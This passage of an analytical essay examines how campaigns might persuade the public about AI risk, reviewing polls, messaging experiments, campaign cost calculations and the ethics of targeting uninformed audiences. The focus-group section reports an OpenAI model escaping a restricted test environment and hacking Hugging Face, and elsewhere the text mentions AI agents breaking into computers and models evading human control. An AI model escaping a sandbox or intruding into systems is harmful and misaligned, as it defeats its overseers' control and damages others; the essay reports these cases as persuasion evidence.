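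The parties' leaders came close to agreeing on data centers, and in Zaller's account, attentive people should move furthest when leaders agree. The rise in opposition that Annenberg measured between spring and summer doesn't clearly show this, because it was about the same among heavy users, light users and non-users of AI. But people who never watch the news can still turn against data centers when their electricity bills rise.

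Advertisements about AI rules themselves were much rarer. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reports that the four House races in the table were part of a campaign by Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that favors regulation, which also spent $2.5 million against two Republican senators. In polls the group commissioned in those House districts, Democrats led Republicans by 7 to 10 points on whom voters trusted to hold AI executives accountable, Curi writes. That lead is bigger than the one AP-NORC found nationally, but the group had an interest in the result, and holding executives accountable is a narrower task than handling AI.

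All these sums were small compared with total election spending. Koltai puts total political ad spending at more than $11 billion, so even the data center ads made up less than 2 percent of it. Cost of living and taxes were the top issues in federal races, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), and Senate ads alone cost $463 million over two weeks starting in late September.

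News coverage could do more than advertising to spread warnings about AI risk. Ortutay and Sanders write that the danger of models evading human control, once found only in science fiction, has become a more pressing concern. When reporters cover a security incident, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers, viewers see a danger that isn't tied to any party, at least until politicians start blaming each other. A big enough story would also reach people like Irene, who would miss an advertisement run in another congressional district.

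### Did the campaign change anyone's mind?

A month after the election, there seems to be no published study of who saw the advertisements about AI or whether their opinions changed. The closest evidence, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), covers advertisements made with AI rather than advertisements about it. Republican strategists say campaigns are still learning to use them.

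The election results can't show what effect the advertising had. Democrats talked more about technology and Republicans suffered heavy losses, but voters had plenty of other reasons to punish the president's party. To isolate the effect of the advertising, researchers would have to compare similar districts with and without it, ideally by interviewing the same people before and after. They would also need to know which advertisements each person had seen, because results from a district where $1 million was spent on advertisements about electricity bills wouldn't show how people respond to warnings about losing control of AI.

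### An experiment on political messages without party labels

The largest relevant experiment took place before the parties began to diverge on AI. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 3,979 people in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy in October and early November 2024. Their preregistered study examined why AI had not become a polarizing issue.

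Participants were randomly assigned to read one of three short speeches by an invented politician, or no speech. The optimistic speech promised new jobs and policies to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted job losses and lower wages and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. None mentioned extinction or loss of control. Participants had to answer questions about the speech correctly before continuing, so almost everyone who finished had received the message.

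| Speech | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

Among people given no speech, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign one of three petitions. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI makes people less likely to act, which could help explain why party leaders had avoided the subject. But the pessimistic speech, the closest to a warning, didn't reduce willingness to sign, so their conclusion fits reassuring and balanced messages better than alarming ones.

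The speeches brought people's views closer together. The optimistic speech reduced support for intervention only among those who started out pessimistic, and the pessimistic speech increased concern about job losses mostly among those who started out optimistic. The Bayesian account predicts this. Zaller would also expect it, because the politician giving the speech had no party, so partisans had no cue to resist it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how Americans would respond to the same words from Trump or a leading Democrat.

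The fall in willingness to sign the petition came from people without a clear prior view. Before the speeches, about 29 percent of participants answered a question about AI and jobs with something that amounted to "don't know" or that the researchers couldn't classify. If they are the weakly committed people whom campaigns hope to win over, then hearing a politician discuss AI made some of them back away. Some may simply have rushed their answer, though, and been just as careless with the petition question.

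Battiston and colleagues found that the speeches' effects did not differ significantly by knowledge of AI or political ideology. That supports the view that most people respond alike once they have received a message, but it is weak evidence against a persuadable middle. Only 24 percent of the control group picked the correct description of how chatbots work from three options, fewer than the third expected from guessing. The analysis also compared people with little knowledge, about two thirds of the sample, with everyone else, so it could not have shown a peak among the moderately informed.

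The effects were larger, in some cases twice as large, among people who made few mistakes on the questions about the speech. This could mean that understanding a message matters even when everyone has to read it. But careful readers may differ from other people in many ways, and excluding careless readers undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect on policy preferences. Between the two surveys, Trump won the American election and Germany's government fell, so a speech heard once had little chance of having a lasting effect. Parties that repeat a message for months might have more success. By October 2026, Tech Oversight had counted 125 Democratic campaigns using messages about technology, so the silence that Battiston and colleagues set out to explain had partly ended.

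### Moving, shrinking or splitting?

The persuadable group could be shifting toward the least attentive people, shrinking, or splitting by party. A split has the most evidence. Two September polls found party gaps of more than 20 points, while Pew had found no gap 15 months earlier. Attentive Republicans have probably become harder to persuade that AI should slow down, because they are the most likely to know that Trump disagrees. Attentive Democrats should be easy to persuade of this, but three quarters of Democrats already think AI is moving too fast, so there are fewer left to convince.

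For the persuadable group to shift toward the least attentive people, warnings about AI risk would have to be loud enough to reach them. So far the loud message has been about data centers. Irene may well have seen an advertisement blaming AI for her electricity bill, which could make her answer a pollster's next question about AI more negatively. She wouldn't have learned from it why anyone thinks AI could escape human control. A serious accident could change this within a week, and people like her might then change their views more than anyone else.

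There is little sign that the persuadable middle is shrinking. The share of people who say they are equally concerned and excited about AI has hardly changed since 2023, whereas it should have fallen if debate were hardening opinions. Many people also changed their answers between spring and summer 2026. Both measurements came before the busiest months of the campaign, so opinions may have hardened since then.

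We can be fairly confident that the party gap is real, but much less confident about what is causing it. If attentive Republicans are following their leaders, the gap should persist as long as Trump keeps arguing against a slowdown. If the campaign caused it by making voters think like partisans for a few weeks, the gap should narrow in polls in early 2027.

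## What the evidence implies for campaigns about AI risk

The people who change their minds most after a warning are not necessarily the ones a campaign should pay to reach, because they may be expensive to find or may forget the warning within a week. Campaigners also have to consider whether people who come to see the danger as greater will do anything about it.

### What a campaign gains from an audience

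A campaign's total effect on a group is the product of four numbers:

total effect = number of people × chance of reaching each one × shift per person reached × share of the shift that lasts

A campaign can measure what it gets for its money by dividing the total effect by the cost. The cost depends largely on the chance of reaching people. If an advertisement costs 1 unit per viewer and only one viewer in five takes it in, the campaign pays 5 units for each person it reaches. The simplest way to compare groups is therefore by the cost per person reached.

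The table combines the shifts that Kestin and Soares measured at the Harvard talk with invented costs.

| Heard about AI risk | A little | A moderate amount | A great deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift per person reached | 12 points | 10 points | 3 points |
| Cost per person reached | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Shift per unit of cost | 4 points | 6.7 points | 3 points |

Newcomers shift 1.2 times as much as moderately informed people, so they are more cost-effective to target only if reaching one costs less than 1.2 times as much, and in the table it costs twice as much. People who have heard a great deal would be more cost-effective to target than moderately informed people only if reaching one cost less than 0.3 times as much, or 0.45 units.

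The real costs could be quite different. Irene doesn't watch the news, but a campaign might reach her cheaply by advertising during a cooking show. The Harvard groups were also small, so the true ratio could easily be below 1 or close to 2.

The size of a group limits how much a campaign can usefully spend on it. The first moderately informed people are cheap to reach because they already watch the news, but the campaign eventually has to reach those who rarely watch it, which costs more. Once reaching another moderately informed person costs more than 2.5 units, the campaign does better to spend 3 units on reaching a newcomer. A small campaign might therefore concentrate on moderately informed people, while a large one should address both groups.

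Campaigns also can't buy a list of people who have heard a moderate amount about AI risk. They buy advertising by age, place, party or viewing habits, so they will often reach people outside this group. Suppose half of the people a campaign reaches are moderately informed, a quarter are newcomers and a quarter have heard a great deal. The average shift would be 8.75 points, compared with 10 if everyone reached were moderately informed. A perfect list would therefore justify paying only about 14 percent more per person reached.

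### Groups that campaigners have called persuadable

Several organizations say they have found the people that campaigns about AI should address. To show that a group is unusually persuadable, a study has to give the same message to people inside and outside the group and find that the group's views change more.

Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a survey of more than 10,000 people, lists five groups that the foundation considered closest to taking political action on AI. The foundation's chief executive called them "tinder-dry". The foundation is a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of AI and encourage action. It published the survey itself and named no other funder.

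*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which two of the foundation's staff wrote with colleagues from other organizations, explains how the foundation found the groups. An algorithm sorted people in the United States and four European countries into 20 segments by their answers to 15 questions designed to divide opinion. The foundation picked five segments whose members worried about AI, or expected it to affect their jobs, and were unusually willing to take civic action. It did not show the segments a message and compare how much their views changed.

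The paper focuses on two of the five groups, which it calls Tech-Positive Urbanites and World Guardians. Both follow the news closely and take part in politics more than most people. World Guardians were the most likely of the five to say that AI has too little regulation. The survey may help a campaign find volunteers, but it doesn't show who would change their mind.

The same paper, which has no funding statement, reports an October 2025 test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about human extinction did worst. But the test had no control group and did not measure opinions before and after. People may find a message compelling because they already agree with it, in which case it would do little to change their opinions.

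The *California AI Compass*, from the research organization Diffusion, does measure change. Diffusion surveyed 1,400 Californians in spring 2025 with TechEquity Collaborative and two polling firms. The report does not name a funder. Diffusion divided respondents into five segments based on their values, worldviews and feelings about AI, and called two of the segments "shiftable".

| Segment | Share of adults | Favor strong laws on AI | Diffusion's judgment |
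|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 14% | 48% | Locked in |
| Hopeful Regulators | 23% | 70% | Already allies |
| Pragmatic Skeptics | 14% | 81% | Shiftable |
| Alarmed Populists | 19% | 82% | Shiftable |
| Cautiously Disengaged | 30% | 69% | Open to persuasion but unlikely to act |

The two "shiftable" segments already supported strong laws the most. Diffusion seems to have used "shiftable" to mean that campaigners could turn these people's worry into political action. The Cautiously Disengaged are closer to the people described as persuadable in the academic debate. They knew the least about AI, and 19 percent were unsure whether they were more concerned or excited about it, the highest share in any segment.

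After people heard messages in favor of regulation, net support for civil rights protections rose by 14 points among Alarmed Populists and by 9 points among the supposedly locked-in Market Optimists. The importance people gave to human oversight of AI rose by 9 points among the Cautiously Disengaged and 7 among Market Optimists. Everyone heard the messages, so some of these changes may have come from answering the same questions twice. The smaller segments had only about 200 members each. These results fit Diffusion's labels less well than they fit the view that most people respond in much the same way.

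In *The UK AI Compass*, a report on Diffusion's British survey, Stone (2026) uses the word "persuadable" even more loosely. The survey found that 17 percent of women and 5 percent of men were undecided about how to vote, and Stone calls the undecided women "a large persuadable bloc". But a woman who hasn't chosen a party may have firm views on AI. Philanthropic donors paid for the survey, and Stone writes that they had no influence over its contents.

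### A randomized test of messages in favor of AI

Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) is better evidence because it reports a randomized experiment. Teneo, a consultancy that advises companies on communications, presents the study as an example of its approach. The firm assigned 2,004 British adults to read either no argument or one of five arguments for AI, each about 150 words long, and then asked whether they supported greater use of AI in the United Kingdom.

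| Argument | Support for greater use of AI |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| AI can be safe and responsible | 45% |
| AI can make everyone better off | 46% |
| AI will make Britain a global success | 48% |
| AI will transform everyday life | 52% |
| AI will improve public services | 56% |

Only the argument about public services had a statistically significant effect. If the six groups were about the same size, an 11-point difference would be unlikely to arise by chance, even with five arguments tested. People who liked this argument mostly mentioned practical improvements to the National Health Service, such as shorter waiting times.

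The experiment also shows why campaigners should be careful with ratings of how compelling a message is. Sixty percent of the people who read that AI could be safe and responsible said the argument was relevant to them, more than for any other argument. Yet their support for AI was no higher than that of the group that read nothing.

Teneo describes 421 participants as "swing voters" who are probably the most open to persuasion. The group is everyone who neither supported nor opposed greater use of AI, or who didn't know. Most of them answered after reading an argument, so the group leaves out anyone whom an argument had moved from undecided to supportive and, if anything, consists mostly of people who had just resisted one.

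The swing voters tended to be older and poorer than average and were less likely to have a degree. But Teneo found no sign that its arguments affected some demographic groups more than others. The argument about public services raised support by 14 points among Labour voters and by 8 among people who hadn't voted in 2024. The non-voters probably include many people who ignore politics, but both samples were too small for a reliable comparison.

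All five arguments favored AI, which should concern campaigners who warn about its risks. A person with no settled view may accept their warning and later accept an argument for using AI in hospitals. The same survey gives some reason to doubt that people dismiss serious dangers as too abstract. When asked to choose AI's most important drawback, 24 percent of respondents picked unpredictable and possibly irreversible harm, and 15 percent picked the loss of middle-income jobs. This result differs from that of the American message test, perhaps because the survey's description of the danger did not mention extinction.

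### What focus groups can add

The consultancy Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they listened. In the first round, they heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because the leaders of AI companies had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

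Before the second round, Engagious replaced that argument with an account of an OpenAI model that had broken out of a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that a real example had made future catastrophes seem plausible.

This idea is worth testing on a larger sample, but the evidence that it persuades people is weak. The summary doesn't give the scores, the number of participants or the sponsor. Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script between rounds, and the second round may have included more receptive people.

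Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, including government testing and an emergency switch for AI systems, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, a campaign for particular rules may not need to convince people that AI could end humanity.

### Choosing the message or choosing the audience

Campaigns can also gain by finding better messages. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 146 experiments in which Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. The average advertisement changed vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in 2020 races below the presidential level, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The campaigns measured these effects immediately after requiring people to view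 the advertisements, so real-life effects would be much smaller.

The best advertisements were considerably more persuasive than the average one. The standard deviation of the advertisements' true effects was roughly half the average effect, so one could easily be 50 percent more or less persuasive than average. Common theories, such as that attacks work better than praise, were poor predictors of which ones would succeed, and what worked in 2018 often didn't work in 2020. Teneo found that British technology workers also predicted poorly. Only about one in five guessed that the argument about public services would persuade the public best, which is no better than picking one of the five arguments at random.

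Suppose a campaign makes five advertisements whose effects follow a bell curve, with an average of 1.2 points and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of the five will have an effect of about 1.8 points on average. If the campaign spent a tenth of its budget on tests that always identified the best advertisement, and the rest on showing it, it would persuade about a third more people than if it spent the whole budget on one chosen without testing. Hewitt and colleagues ran more detailed simulations and concluded that campaigns should spend over 10 percent of their media budgets on experiments. Several of them work for Swayable, the company that sold the campaigns these tests.

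A campaign can also show different messages to different people. MIT News' *Study* describes a 2022 test of this approach by Ben Tappin and four colleagues. They showed more than 23,000 people advertisements about an immigration bill and universal basic income, and used the results to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. They then tested the predictions on more than 5,000 other people. Choosing an advertisement by one trait, such as party, could be 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. Adding more traits brought no further gain.

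If the best single advertisement raised support by 3 points, a 70 percent gain from targeting would add only about 2 more points. The gains from targeting also differed between the two issues and were smaller in a second experiment. For a small campaign on AI, testing on 23,000 people could easily cost more than the targeting would be worth.

Asking a chatbot to tailor a message is much cheaper, but it may not help. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments, with 1,862 and 1,819 people, in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, argued against people's views on immigration or on education in schools. The model wrote a generic message, wrote one tailored to the reader, argued in a conversation, or asked questions that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change their minds.

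Attitudes generally moved by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than a single general message, and the experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* also found that GPT-4's tailored messages were no more persuasive than its best untailored one. Tappin's result may differ because his team had tested which advertisement worked on which people, while GPT-4's messages were tailored without such testing.

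*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found an advantage for messages matched to personality in four studies. It estimated that better matching would persuade about 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. But it used people's ratings of how persuasive an advertisement was to count how many were persuaded, and both Teneo's experiment and AI Impacts' polls suggest that such ratings can be misleading.

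These studies all compare messages, whereas the persuadable middle is a claim about whom to show them to. The most direct evidence for that claim comes from field experiments in which campaigns first surveyed voters to find those who might be persuadable on an issue such as abortion, then contacted only them. Mother Jones reports that Kalla and Broockman put the average effect at about 1.65 percentage points. They found an average effect of zero for general-election campaigning as a whole. But the surveys are expensive and the groups are small. If the persuadable group made up a tenth of the electorate, the campaign would shift the overall result by less than 0.2 points.

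### How quickly persuasion fades

A campaign gains little from a shift in opinion that fades before people act on it. In *How Quickly We Forget* (2013), Hill, Lo, Vavreck and Zaller studied advertising in the 2000 presidential election and in races below the presidential level in 2006. Most of the effect on voters faded quickly, although some of it lasted at least six weeks in the presidential race. In the 2006 races, the initial effects were larger but faded faster and more completely.

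They suggested that viewers form opinions in two ways. Some adjust their overall impression of a candidate as they watch, and keep it after forgetting the advertisement. Others form an opinion only when asked, using whatever they still remember, so the advertisement's effect lasts no longer than their memory of it.

Timing matters because the effects of messages fade. If an effect halved every week, an advertisement shown one week before a vote would have eight times as much influence as one shown four weeks before. A campaign that wanted a lasting change in opinion, for example to support new laws over several years, would have to keep repeating its message or find one whose effect faded more slowly.

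The 2006 results suggest that weakly held views might fade faster, because voters usually know less about candidates for lower offices. But those races also differed from the presidential one in other ways, such as news coverage. Other evidence suggests otherwise. Persuasion faded faster among policy professionals in Coppock's flat tax experiment and among moderately knowledgeable people in the research that Baum and colleagues mentioned.

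Even if newcomers remember a warning perfectly, they are vulnerable to the next message. In the earlier Bayesian example, the scientists' warning moved Irene from 20 to 45 percent and Tom from 20 to 30 percent. If an equally credible expert then puts the danger at 20 percent, Irene falls to about 37 percent and Tom to about 28. She loses a third of her shift and he loses a sixth, although she is still twice as far as Tom from where they started.

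A difference in how much of their shift each group kept would affect how a campaign should spend its budget. If newcomers kept two thirds of their shift and moderately informed people kept five sixths, newcomers would be the better buy only if reaching them cost at most 0.96 times as much. If moderately informed people forgot faster instead, that limit would rise above 1.2. At the costs in the cost table, newcomers would be the better buy if the share of the shift they kept was more than 1.67 times the share moderately informed people kept.

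### Persuading people who already agree to care more

Many people who already think AI is dangerous do nothing about it. In the poll Jain described, a quarter of voters expected AI to cause human extinction but did not list AI among their top issues.

Suppose a campaign changed the minds of a tenth of the 73 percent who didn't expect extinction. If they then behaved like the voters who already expected it, fewer than one in ten of them would put AI among their top two issues, and the share of voters naming AI would rise by less than 1 percentage point. If the campaign instead convinced a tenth of the quarter of voters who are worried but inactive to make AI a priority, the share would rise by 2.5 points, from 6 to 8.5 percent.

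*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that this kind of change is necessary because officials and lobbyists mostly decide policy on issues that the public ranks low. It recommends starting with harms that people already care about, such as lost jobs and damage to children. But it acknowledges that this might lead only to narrow measures, such as age limits for chatbots, that do nothing about larger dangers.

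The calculation also assumes that priorities are as easy to change as beliefs, but priorities may be much harder to change. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, a pessimistic speech about AI and jobs made people more likely to want politicians to intervene but no more likely to sign a petition. Someone who ranks AI below the cost of living may have considered both and still care more about paying her rent.

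Even voters who consider AI an important issue may not base their vote on it. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz compared voters' views before and after campaigns, wars, disasters and economic upheavals. When an issue became prominent, voters rarely switched to the politician whose position they preferred. More often, they had already chosen a politician and then adopted that politician's position. Suppose a Republican worries about AI and learns during a campaign that President Trump opposes slowing it down. On Lenz's evidence, she is more likely to stop worrying about the pace of AI than to vote for a Democrat.

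Lenz also found that voters do judge politicians on their performance. A serious AI accident could therefore cost a government votes even if few people had voted on AI policy before. A campaign might do better to persuade politicians that voters would blame them for an accident than to ask voters to choose between two detailed plans. Campaigns can also use petitions, donations and party primaries, where a small number of committed people can matter more than in a general election.

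### Reaching inattentive people through stories and friends

Irene may never watch a debate about AI, but she watches films and talks to her sister. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war, as entertainment that drew public attention to a danger. It also notes that audiences could connect the drama to cities that bombs had destroyed. People have no comparable memory of an AI takeover, and years of films about killer robots could make the idea seem like fantasy.

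Real stories seem to attract more interest than warnings about extinction. The paper finds that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from August 2021 to September 2025, even after well-known experts signed a statement about the danger. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far more in August 2025, when news reports linked a teenager's death to a chatbot, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. But searches measure interest rather than changes of opinion, and someone who wants to protect children from chatbots may never have thought about humans losing control of AI.

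Attentive people could be a better audience than the cost table suggests if they talk to others about AI risk. In the table, people who have heard a great deal yield only 3 points per unit of cost. But suppose three in ten of them then explain the argument to one newcomer, who shifts by 12 points. That adds 3.6 points at no extra cost, for a total of 6.6, almost as much as the campaign gets from moderately informed people who don't pass the message on. Nadia's opinion may hardly change, but her sister-in-law might be more willing to listen to her than to an advertisement. Nobody seems to have measured how often people pass on warnings about AI, or how persuasive they are when they do.

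### Is it fair to target people who know little?

If uninformed people are easy to persuade because they know few arguments against a message, a campaign that targets them may be exploiting their ignorance. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler found that such people rely more on cues such as how expert a speaker seems. A false warning from someone who seems expert could therefore persuade them as easily as a true one.

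The concern is greater when campaigns match messages to people's personal weaknesses. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings on political advertisements matched to viewers' personalities. In three studies, the warnings did not remove the advertisements' persuasive advantage. So a campaign can't make manipulation harmless just by disclosing it.

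A campaigner can reply that an AI catastrophe would harm people like Irene as much as anyone else, so they have as strong a claim to be informed. Campaigns that address only well-informed people leave them to hear about AI from others who want their attention, including companies that sell it. Choosing an audience because it lacks information is also different from choosing it because it won't notice a bad argument. Public health campaigns, for example, deliberately look for people who know little about a disease because they have the most to learn.

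A campaign can check which of these it is doing by telling people the best objections and seeing whether its message still works. AI Impacts' first poll and the Harvard talk suggest that a warning may remain more persuasive when the objections come with replies. A campaign could include the strongest objection in its message and measure the effect of the whole message. This would probably persuade fewer people at first, but those it did persuade would be better prepared when they met the objection elsewhere.

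Campaigners should also tell newcomers how much experts disagree. Unlike Nadia, Irene doesn't know that a speaker who considers extinction almost certain is far more worried than the average AI researcher, so she can't take that into account. Telling her might weaken the warning or even reassure her, but a campaign that claims to be informing her has to accept that result.
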